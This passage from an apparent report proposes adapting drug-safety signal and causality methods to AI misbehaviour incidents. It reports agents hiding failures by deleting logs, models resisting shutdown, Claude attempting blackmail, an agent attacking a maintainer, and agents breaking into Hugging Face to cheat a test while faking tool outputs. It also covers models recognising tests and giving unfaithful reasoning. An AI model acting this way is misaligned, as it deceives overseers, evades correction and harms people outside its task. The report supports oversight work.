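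For an AI system, dechallenge means removing one suspected cause. The assessor can clarify the instruction, take out the planted text, or swap in a different model while keeping everything else the same. If the other model deletes the log just as often, the setup is more likely to be the cause than anything peculiar to the first model, unless both models share the fault.

Clarifying the instruction may not show whether the agent was confused or hiding a failure. Suppose the agent stops deleting logs once the prompt says "keep all logs". A confused agent would stop, but so would an agent that wanted to hide its failure and also obeyed direct orders. To distinguish them, an assessor can leave the instruction vague and change what the agent would gain by deleting the log. In one version of the folder, the log records a failed repair, and in the other, the same log records a successful one. An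 agent that is only tidying up should delete both equally often, whereas an agent that is hiding failure should mostly delete the log of the failed repair.

For an AI system, the equivalent of rechallenge is rerunning the original session from its saved state. Doctors can seldom give a patient the suspected drug again, but a developer can restore a copy of the session in an isolated environment and run it hundreds of times. The runs will differ because a language model normally picks each word partly at random.

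The top category of the WHO-UMC system also requires a specific event or a recognised drug effect. The closest match to a specific event is an act that ordinary faults rarely produce. The match for a recognised effect would be a known mechanism, such as training that rewarded the appearance of success. Researchers may find signs of such a mechanism in the model's written reasoning. They can also look for patterns in its internal computations that accompany deception, although these methods are still experimental. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, though it found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models.

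### What reruns can show

Suppose the assessor restores the log-deletion session and runs it 300 times with no deletions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the deletion rate is still about 1%. If two million sessions a month resemble this one, up to 20,000 a month could end in a deletion.

Failure to reproduce the act is weak evidence that the model didn't do it or won't do it again. If the model deletes the log once in 10,000 such sessions, 300 reruns have about a 3% chance of reproducing the deletion.

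Positive results can also mislead. If the agent deletes the log in 2 of 50 reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the assessor then swaps in a log that records success and sees no deletions in another 50 runs, that is only weak evidence of concealment. Even if the log's contents made no difference, both deletions would fall in the first group about a quarter of the time.

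With 300 runs of each kind, the same pattern would be 12 deletions against none, which would happen by chance about once in 4,600 tries. The assessor could then largely rule out chance, but would still have to check that the two logs did not also differ in some other way, such as length or file name.

The deletion rate can also depend on where the reruns start. A rerun from just before the deletion keeps everything the agent had already written, including any plan to delete the log. If 40% of those reruns end in a deletion but only 1% of reruns from the user's first message do, then the agent rarely takes the line of thought that leads to deletion, but often deletes the log once it has. A developer might find it more useful to learn what triggers that line of thought than to block the final command.

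### Where reruns and reasoning traces mislead

A model may behave differently in a rerun if it recognises the rerun as a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

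A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, or it may take liberties because it thinks nothing it does is real. In Anthropic's incidents, the model took liberties because it wrongly believed this. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. An assessor can reduce the effect of such suspicions on a rerun by using the session's original files and tool outputs instead of stand-ins, and by setting aside runs in which the model remarks that it may be in a test. This won't exclude runs in which the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it.

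Sometimes nobody can recreate the session. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. The security reasons for this were good, but it prevented the best available test of cause. A developer could instead keep such a model runnable in an isolated facility until the assessment ends.

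A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, though it is the most tempting evidence of the model's aim. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models mentioned hints about the right answer in test questions when those hints had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the mistake of trusting a model's own account recurred in 2026. Anthropic's July diagnosis relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and noze reports that the company later regretted making such strong claims on that basis alone. The September diagnosis drew on resampled transcripts and other tests.

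The record of actions can be false too. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked tool outputs by making one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but they could not rule out better ones, which would be harder to find.

The model's reasoning is still worth reading, though some parts deserve more trust than others. A model can easily write an innocent explanation for an act, whether or not it is true. If the model writes that an act is off limits just before doing it, that is harder to explain away. The main innocent reading is that the model was playing a role, which the assessor can check by seeing whether the prompt gave it one.

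### An adapted scale

This report proposes the scale below, which uses the WHO-UMC categories to rate how likely it is that one stated aim led to one act. Nobody has tested it.

| Category | Requirements | Missing-log example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The reason to act came first; tests have excluded the rival causes; the act recurs in reruns and becomes rare when the aim has nothing to gain; two kinds of evidence apart from the act support the aim | The agent deletes logs of failed repairs but not of successful ones, and its reasoning mentions the user's check |
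| Probable | The reason to act came first; the rival causes are unlikely; one kind of evidence apart from the act supports the aim | The agent wrote that the log would expose the failure, and no script or instruction explains the deletion |
| Possible | The reason to act came first, but a rival cause explains the act equally well, or nothing apart from the act supports the aim | The agent emptied the whole folder after a failed repair |
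| Unlikely | The act came before the reason for it, or a rival cause explains the act better | The agent deleted the log before running the test that failed |
| Conditional | Someone is collecting the missing evidence and has a deadline | The customer is retrieving the transcript |
| Unassessable | The evidence is missing or contradictory and nobody can recover it | The transcript expired after 30 days |

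A case needs to meet only one of the two conditions for "unlikely", which removes the inconsistency between the table and the commentary in the original guidance. "Conditional" has a deadline because a developer with a release at stake could otherwise leave a case open indefinitely.

An agent that destroys the evidence shouldn't benefit from the "unassessable" category. If an agent wiped the transcript that would have shown why it acted, the assessor should open a second case about the wiping.

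Few cases will reach "certain". The Uppsala Monitoring Centre also expects few reports to reach its own top category, and considers the strictness useful because those that do have special value. For AI, "certain" requires reruns, so an outsider with only a screenshot can never assign it.

Assessors could give a Bayesian percentage instead of a category. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt at something close to this, in a review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Two reviewers weighed the evidence formally and found that doing so forced them to look at it from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. Nobody has measured the rates that a percentage would require, so categories with written reasons seem more honest for now.

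The scale doesn't measure how bad the act was. An assessor could rate that on the two axes METR (2026) uses for incidents in its June progress report. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Rating overreach requires deciding whether the agent acted knowingly, which is part of judging the cause, so it makes sense to rate the cause first.

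### The shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

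The obvious alternative to misalignment is that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to allow a shutdown even if that interfered with the task, and 2% when it was told that the shutdown instruction outranked all others.

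Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, did a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times.

| What the team changed | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model had no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told the model in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Said that shutdown took priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
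| Also said that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Sent the shutdown message only after the model had finished, with the original instructions | 100% |

The 7% cannot be compared with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to save work. The team also tested its clearest instructions on o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each, and saw no resistance. By the rule of three, the true rate could be up to 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each of the other two models.

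The condition in the last row of the table changes what the model stands to lose, as the test with the two logs did. The shutdown is just as final, but the model no longer has a task to protect. If Gemini had been trying to survive, it should have resisted here too, but it never did.

The third row is harder to interpret because the team made two changes at once, stating the priority and explaining how to comply. It added the explanation after noticing that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought that was how to shut down. Some of the early "resistance" may have been this misunderstanding.

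Gemini's reasoning also showed signs of test recognition. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance notice, it included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Such doubts appeared in 89% of the non-compliant runs in which the model had been told to allow a shutdown, though there were fewer of these runs.

Critics of the reanalysis fairly point out that if an instruction stops the behaviour, this may mean only that the model ranks obedience above finishing its task. In that case, it would still tend to remove obstacles whenever nobody had forbidden the particular method, and no prompt can list every method. The DeepMind team makes a narrower claim, that this experiment is poor evidence of a drive to survive. Both can be right, because a model could remove obstacles to finish its task without having survival as an aim.

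On the adapted scale, the aim "to avoid being shut down" is unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The aim "to finish the task whatever the shutdown message said" is possible for all three, because the original instructions could be read as allowing it. Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs after an instruction that directly addressed the conflict, so ambiguity is a poor explanation, and the second aim is probable if its reasoning supports it. The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, so it is still unknown whether it would resist after finishing its task. Its rating for the survival aim would be conditional until someone runs that version.

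### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent running on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored this incident higher than any other they found, but the score did not establish where the agent's aim came from.

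The post followed the rejection and named the maintainer, which fits an aim of punishing or pressuring him. But the case for other causes is unusually strong. A person could have ordered the post, or written it and published it under the agent's name. The agent's anonymous owner later denied doing either and published the file that set the agent's personality, which told it to hold strong opinions and push back when challenged. An agent following those instructions might attack a critic without any aim of its own.

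The denial comes from the person with the most to lose by admitting they ordered the act, so it is weak evidence on its own. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own personality files. If the agent wrote the combative lines, they are part of the act that needs explaining. Only a dated history of the file would show who added them.

The best rating from public evidence is therefore "possible". Someone with the logs could improve on it by rebuilding the session in a copy of the project and running it 300 times with the published file and 300 times without the combative lines. If the attacks stopped without those lines, the owner's instructions would be the more likely cause. The owner says the agent switched between models from several companies, so the assessor would first have to find out which one wrote the post. Until then, no developer could tell whether its own commitment applied.

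### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence about the July incident is far better. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. Agents in a security test were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

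METR used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about, or gaining access to, the software that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
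| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the agents' main reason was to understand the scoring software so they could find a way to pass the test by cheating. The suspected aim could therefore be stated as "to get a passing score by forbidden means, including attacks on outside systems".

The setup contributed a good deal. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed agents to look for other routes. The agents were not fully separated, and some treated messages from other agents as orders. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the models to cooperate in certain cases.

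Ambiguous instructions, though, are a poor explanation. The agents' instructions restricted them to one intended method and warned that any other would fail. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, so the situation did not force every agent to take part. Only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none of them did so.

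The agents' reasoning is better evidence here than usual, because they seem to have written it without expecting it to be used against them. They worked hard to falsify the record of their commands but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, though the investigators were unsure.

On the adapted scale, the aim of cheating the test by forbidden means rates as probable. A rating of certain would require reruns, which are impossible because the main model was withdrawn. The 700 participating agents don't count as separate reruns, because they read one another's messages and some cited the others' participation as a reason to continue.

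Another weakness of the table of reasons is that the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI tool that produced them, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. That bias would probably make the motives look better than they were, so it doesn't weaken the rating much.

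The aim "to deceive the people overseeing the test" is rated lower, as unlikely, for most of the agents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that when they tried to alter transcripts, their target was an automated scorer. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so this summary does not independently confirm the report. A few transcripts would need separate ratings, such as the one in which an agent wrote a misleading description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. A commitment that mentions only "deceiving human overseers" might therefore not cover the largest known incident of its kind.

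### Whether anyone can read intent into a model's behaviour

Some researchers think the whole exercise assumes too much. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In one celebrated anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this for an invented word. She may have been signing about the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied video recordings and found that Nim often repeated signs his teachers had just made.

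Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming. They argue that researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, lack a theory that predicts what scheming should look like, and use words such as "wants" and "pretends" where a plainer description would do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collect related criticisms, including that some experiments push models towards unethical behaviour and that a model may be role-playing an evil AI. A test may also show that a model can scheme when prompted, but not that it tends to.

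An experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, shows why these criticisms matter. They gave Claude fictional emails from which it could infer that a manager planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail by threatening to reveal the affair. Critics say that the experimenters had practically written the blackmail into the scene. In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have the same goals, and most models still attempted blackmail. That weakens the objection that an assigned goal drove the behaviour. But the researchers could not say how much a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup each contributed, so misalignment rates as a "possible" cause on the adapted scale.

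Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer the critics with incidents from everyday use. This avoids the problem of artificial settings but makes the reliance on anecdotes worse, because a screenshot has no control condition. The stronger reply is that AI researchers, unlike Terrace and his rivals, can put the same model back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail. The DeepMind team did this, and its results were evidence against the more dramatic interpretation. The method can also produce evidence against an innocent explanation, as Grok 4's 67% did for ambiguity.

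On this scale, saying that an agent aims to hide failures means predicting that it will delete logs that record failures, leave other logs alone, and find another way to hide the failures if deletion is blocked. An assessor can test each prediction without deciding whether the model has experiences or intentions in the human sense. The word "aim" is a useful summary if all of the predictions hold, and the assessor should drop it if they fail.

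Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this is much evidence that future systems would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Palisade ran a single study of a single task, the task involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. These are good reasons to be cautious about forecasts, but they don't affect the rating of an act that has already happened, because rating it doesn't require predicting what a more powerful system would do.

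## Confirming a signal and choosing who decides

Causality ratings describe single cases, so someone still has to decide whether a group of cases shows that the drug causes the event. For a drug approved for the whole EU, EMA staff validate the signal, a committee member from a national regulator confirms it, and the full committee assesses it. A signal can be closed at any step, and whoever closes it has to record why.

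### Validating a flagged pair

Drug A, the hypothetical drug with 20 reports of liver failure, crossed every statistical threshold. A reviewer now has to check whether the reports themselves justify further work. The European Medicines Agency lists what to consider under three headings: previous awareness, strength of the evidence, and clinical relevance.

To assess previous awareness, the reviewer checks whether the leaflet for Drug A already lists liver failure, whether the leaflet for another product with the same active substance lists it, and whether a regulator has already assessed the question. If another brand's leaflet lists the reaction, the company usually only has to update its own to match.

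To judge the strength of the evidence, the reviewer reads the cases. Suppose the 20 reports break down like this:

| Step | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Reports behind the statistical flag | 20 |
| After merging 3 duplicates | 17 |
| After setting aside 5 with no treatment dates or liver tests | 12 |
| After setting aside 4 patients with viral hepatitis or a paracetamol overdose | 8 |

Seven of the remaining eight patients fell ill between two and six weeks after their first dose, and three recovered after stopping the drug. The reviewer also searches related terms and finds six reports of hepatitis with the same timing. Acute liver failure affects fewer than 10 people per million each year in rich countries, so at most 0.4 cases would be expected among the about 40,000 people who took Drug A for a year. The checklist also covers the dose, a possible mechanism and the quality of the documents.

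Clinical relevance covers how serious the reaction is, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects vulnerable patients or people who misuse the drug. Liver failure is clearly clinically relevant. The checklist has no scoring or pass mark, so two reviewers could reach different decisions when the evidence is weaker. A reviewer's decision not to validate a signal applies only to the evidence available at the time, and new cases can reopen the question.

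### Confirming it within 30 days

EMA enters the validated signal in a tracking database, where it goes to the rapporteur, the committee member responsible for that drug. The rapporteur has 30 days to decide whether the full committee should look at it. The European Medicines Agency gives four examples of reasons to decline:

- another procedure is already dealing with the signal;
- other products with the same substance already list the reaction;
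- regulators have reviewed it before and there is little new evidence;
- the evidence or the clinical relevance is too limited.

A rapporteur who does not confirm a signal has to send the reason to EMA and the committee, and EMA passes it on to the companies. If a signal concerns several rapporteurs, it goes forward once one of them confirms it, so one sceptical assessor cannot stop it.

Signals for drugs approved only by national regulators get a weaker check at this step. According to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), if no country has taken the lead on a substance, the authority that validated a signal also confirms it. A lead country can also do both. When one authority does both, the committee is the first separate body to see the signal.

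A company that finds an issue needing urgent attention, such as an unexpected rise in deaths during a trial, must notify regulators within three working days rather than thirty days. The European Medicines Agency asks companies not to use this route for less urgent matters, because too many alerts would make it useless.

### Assessment by the committee

EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has one member from each EU country, along with independent experts and representatives of doctors and patients. It first sets the signal's priority by considering how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, what would happen to patients who stopped, and whether similar drugs might share the problem. Likely public concern can also raise the priority, which is sensible as long as it affects only the order of work and not the verdict.

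The committee then appoints a rapporteur for the assessment and usually asks the company that developed the drug to submit a review of all its data. The company normally has two months to reply and the committee has 60 days to assess the reply, though either period can be shorter or longer. If Drug A crossed the threshold on 1 March and EMA validated the signal by 15 March, the rapporteur would have until 14 April to confirm it. The committee would discuss the signal in May, receive the company's review in July and reach a conclusion in September, about six months after the drug crossed the threshold. It can recommend protective measures sooner if patients need them.

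The company can comment on the preliminary assessment but has no vote. The committee can also widen the question to a whole class of drugs. EMA publishes the recommendations and a cumulative list of every signal the committee has discussed. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026) reports, for example, that the committee took up a signal about medicines made from human antibodies in October 2026.

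An assessment can have more than two outcomes. The European Medicines Agency calls a risk "identified" when there is enough evidence that the drug causes the harm, and "potential" when there is reason to suspect the drug but not enough evidence to conclude that it is the cause.

### What companies no longer have to send

A 2012 regulation required companies to search EudraVigilance and to tell regulators at once about any signal they validated there. The authorities began with a pilot covering a limited list of substances. Between February 2018 and December 2025, the European Medicines Agency and national regulators received 61 such notifications. They accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one.

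Implementing Regulation 2025/1466 dropped the requirement from August 2025. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), every company with a drug on the European market must now monitor the database as an additional source, but handles what it finds through its own process. The company must still keep its leaflet up to date, describe signals in its periodic safety reports, and notify urgent issues within three working days.

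EMA planned to revise its signal guideline, Module IX, in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of August, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* still described the revisions as upcoming and had no draft out for consultation. Readers therefore need the newer documents as well as the 2017 module, because those documents replace its rules on company notifications. A new EU medicines law, published on 3 December 2026 and applying from December 2028, will cut EMA's committees for human medicines from five to two but keep PRAC, according to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report.

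Only one confirmed signal in almost eight years does not show that companies are bad at finding signals, because EMA and national regulators were searching the same database and had probably found most of the real problems already. No regulator searches an AI developer's logs, so if the developer doesn't pass on what it finds there, nobody else will find it.

### The 2025 figures

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
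|---|---|
| Reports received after approval, including follow-ups | 1,765,581 |
| Individual cases behind them | about 1.13 million |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed | 1,201 |
| Closed without validation | 894 |
| Kept under monitoring | 99 |
| Still under review at the end of the year | 175 |
| Sent to the committee | 33 |
| Signals the committee took up, including 27 from national regulators | 60 |
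| Changes to product information | 26 |

The stages in these European Medicines Agency (EMA) figures are not neatly nested. EMA's 1,201 potential signals concern only substances in drugs approved for the whole EU. Of those signals, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from scientific articles, and 4% from other regulators.

The early steps remove far more potential signals than the later ones. Of the 927 on which EMA reached a decision that year, excluding those it was still monitoring or reviewing, only 33 (about one in 28) went to the committee. Of the committee's 60 signals, 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. Among the other 39, 26 (two-thirds) led to a change in the product information that doctors and patients read, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and one, about a chikungunya vaccine in elderly people, led to a formal EU review.

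That high share could mean that the early reviewers select well, or that they are too strict and discard real reactions. The totals fit either explanation. An organisation could find out by having different reviewers reopen a random sample of closed signals. If they reopened 100 of the 894 and found none that should have been validated, up to 3% of the 894, or about 27 signals, could still have been closed wrongly.

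### Clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In early March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after a vaccinated person died with multiple blood clots. Denmark and other countries soon suspended the vaccine altogether. On 14 March AstraZeneca announced that it knew of 15 clots in the deep veins and 22 in the lungs among more than 17 million vaccinated people, far fewer than expected in a population that size.

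That comparison was weak because it set reported cases against the number that actually occur, and most cases of any illness go unreported. It also grouped common kinds of clot together, which could hide an unusual one.

Doctors in several countries were seeing patients with clots in the veins that drain the brain, or in several vessels at once, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. The combination is unusual because a low platelet count usually causes bleeding. On 15 March the Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, recommended suspending the vaccine. The institute had seven reports among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when about one case would have been expected within 14 days.

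EMA's committee held an extra meeting and gave its preliminary findings on 18 March. It had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, again fewer than expected. But among people under 50, it had 12 reports of clots in the brain's veins within 14 days of vaccination, compared with an expected average of 1.35. There were also five reports of widespread clotting, when fewer than one was expected.

The committee's excess was much stronger evidence than Germany's. If one case is expected, seven or more will occur by chance about once in 12,000 tries. A regulator watching 25,000 kinds of event, each with one expected case, would therefore see about two such clusters by chance alone. If 1.35 cases are expected, twelve or more will occur by chance once in 45 million tries, so a cluster that large would be very unlikely even among 25,000 kinds of event.

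Publicity could not easily explain the excess either, because the committee compared the reports with the expected number of cases, not with other reports. Publicity can lead doctors to report more of the real cases, but it cannot create new ones, so the total should stay near the expected number unless doctors misdiagnose patients or report them twice.

The committee then examined 62 cases of clots in the brain's veins and 24 of clots in the abdomen, all reported by 22 March. By then, about 25 million people in the European Economic Area and the UK had received the vaccine. Eighteen of the 86 patients had died. On 7 April, a month after the process began, the committee concluded that the unusual clots with low platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect.

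There were few cases, but the illness was so rare and distinctive that chance was a poor explanation. Most cases appeared within two weeks of vaccination, and regulators knew roughly how many people had been vaccinated. There was also a plausible mechanism. The blood thinner heparin occasionally provokes antibodies that activate platelets, which causes clots and uses up the platelets. Norwegian doctors described five patients among about 130,000 vaccinated people and found high levels of similar antibodies in all five.

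### Suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 Iceland's regulator told EMA about reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking semaglutide or a related drug, liraglutide. EMA's committee began reviewing about 150 possible cases.

Suicidal thoughts are serious enough that the reports deserved investigation, but they could not settle the question as the vaccine reports had. By then people had used these drugs for more than 20 million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year). US government surveys find that roughly one adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. If the same were true of these patients, there would have been about a million cases even without the drugs. With 150 reports from a million possible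 cases, nobody can tell whether the drugs raise the number of cases, lower it or have no effect on it.

The committee asked the companies for more data in late 2023 and looked at studies with a comparison group. A January 2024 study of US health records by Wang and colleagues covered more than 240,000 people with overweight or obesity who were prescribed semaglutide or other weight-loss drugs. New suicidal thoughts appeared in the records of 0.11% of the semaglutide group and 0.43% of the others. EMA also ran its own study of health records.

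The US difference is probably too large to be a real benefit. Doctors may have steered patients with a psychiatric history towards other drugs, or the people who got semaglutide may have been healthier in ways the records missed. The result is reasonable evidence against a large increase in risk but poor evidence that semaglutide prevents suicidal thoughts.

In April 2024, after a nine-month process, the committee concluded that the available evidence did not support a causal link between five GLP-1 drugs and these events. It did not change the drugs' product information, but it asked the companies to keep monitoring for the events.

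In August 2024, after the signal had been closed, Schoretsanitis and colleagues reported that suicidal thoughts made up a larger share of semaglutide's reports in the World Health Organization's database than of other drugs' reports, with a reporting odds ratio of 1.45 (1.18 to 1.77). The analysis ran to the end of August 2023, so it included reports made after the European review had made headlines. This statistical flag could not overturn a conclusion based on better evidence, but a regulator without a record of the closed signal might have restarted the review.

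The United States took longer to settle the matter because the FDA already required a warning on GLP-1 drugs approved for weight loss, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. In January 2024 the FDA said that it had found no evidence of a causal link but could not rule out a small risk. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with about 108,000 participants and found no increase in risk. In January 2026 it asked the makers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove the warning.

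### The Bradford Hill considerations

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. EMA calls them a useful method for assessing signals. He did not intend them as a checklist with a score, and only one is close to essential, which is that the cause must come before the effect. Applied to the two cases, they look like this:

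| Consideration | Question about the cases | Vaccine and clots | GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | How far above the expected number are they? | 12 against 1.35 | No excess in trials |
| Consistency | Do separate sources agree? | Several countries saw the same illness | Health records and trials did not support the reports |
| Specificity | Is the event unusual or tied to one cause? | Very unusual combination | Many other causes |
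| Timing | Did the event follow the treatment at a sensible interval? | Mostly within two weeks | It followed treatment, as common events often do |
| Dose | Does more of the drug bring more of the event? | Little to learn, as people got a standard dose | No clear pattern to explain |
| Plausibility | Is there a possible mechanism? | Antibodies that activate platelets | The drugs act on brain areas that affect appetite and reward |
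| Coherence | Does the explanation fit what else is known? | Laboratory tests fitted | Weight loss could improve or worsen mood |
| Experiment | What happens when someone changes the exposure? | Trials were too small for so rare an event | Randomised trials found no increase |
| Analogy | Do similar products do this? | Heparin causes a similar illness | An earlier weight-loss drug, rimonabant, caused psychiatric harm |

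Counting how many criteria each case meets would be misleading. Plausibility and analogy gave some reason to suspect the GLP-1 drugs, and regulators were right to investigate, but evidence from randomised trials outweighed both criteria. For the vaccine, the strength and specificity of the association made up for the lack of a trial large enough to detect the reaction.

An AI's false claims of finished work resemble the GLP-1 reports, while an agent copying its own weights to an outside server is closer to the vaccine case. Investigators can study the false claims through reruns, a kind of experiment that drug regulators had to wait for.

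### A validation checklist for misbehavior signals

An AI developer could keep EMA's three headings and rewrite the questions under them. Suppose Model M, which drew 40 reports of false claims about finished work, has crossed the developer's threshold.

| Heading | Question | Invented answer for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous awareness | Do the release documents or a closed signal already describe this? | Yes, but at a quarter of the present rate |
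| Strength | How many reports remain after removing duplicates and tests? | 34 of 40 |
| Strength | How many of those have a full transcript and tool log? | 22 |
| Strength | In how many did the tools report accurately, so that M had the facts? | 13 |
| Strength | Do those cases share a pattern? | 10 of the 13 came at the end of sessions longer than three hours |
| Strength | Does the pattern appear in logs that users did not complain about? | Yes, in 6 of 2,000 long sessions |
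| Relevance | What harm followed, and what could follow? | 4 customers released untested code |
| Relevance | Have the model's permissions changed? | Yes, it can now release code without approval |

The signal is valid because a known behaviour has become more common and its consequences have grown. A reviewer can validate it without settling whether M lost track of its work or learned to look successful, which is a question for the assessment. If the developer required proof of a misaligned aim before validating any signal, it would never gather the evidence needed for that proof.

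The reviewer should answer every question in writing, including the ones that count against a signal. The developer should record who changed the questions and when, so nobody can quietly add a requirement that the current signal doesn't meet.

### Deadlines that fit the product

Europe's timetable would be too slow for AI. Six months from flag to conclusion suits a drug that stays on the market for decades, but a developer may replace a model after three months. The assessment would then concern a model that had already been replaced, and the developer could argue that its promise no longer applied.

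A developer might allow five working days for validation, another five for confirmation and 30 days for assessment, with a faster route for listed acts such as copying weights. These figures are suggestions, and the shortest useful period depends on how long it takes to retrieve transcripts and do a few hundred reruns. The clock should start when the count crosses the threshold or the report arrives, not when the developer decides there is a problem.

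The rule also needs a default for missed deadlines. If the assigned person has not decided by the deadline, the signal could pass automatically to the next body, as if that person had confirmed it. Delay would then increase scrutiny. An open signal should also carry over to the model's successor unless tests show that the successor does not behave the same way.

### A record of closed signals

European regulators have to record the dates, analyses, decisions and reasons for every step so that others can trace them later. For an AI developer, the entries for closed signals may be the most valuable part of such a record, because a dismissed case will disappear unless the developer keeps a file, while one that led to a published warning will attract attention anyway.

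Each entry should name the model version, the evidence, the person who closed the signal, the reason, and what new evidence would reopen it. For example, an entry might include "Closed on 12 May. We traced nine of the 11 deletions to a clean-up script, but the transcripts for the other two are missing. The signal should be reopened if one deletion occurs with the script disabled." If such a deletion occurs in August, a reviewer unfamiliar with the earlier case will know to reopen it.

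The record also lets outsiders judge the process without seeing customers' data. A developer could publish how many signals it opened and closed each quarter, how many it closed for each type of reason, and how many it later reopened. If it closed 40 for "user error" and none for any other reason, that would deserve questions, though it would not prove bad faith.

### Why the product team should not decide

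A product team knows its system best and should supply evidence and comment on the draft assessment, as drug companies do. But it also wants to release the product, often by a certain date. Its members may accept the first innocent explanation they find, which is a bigger risk than lying.

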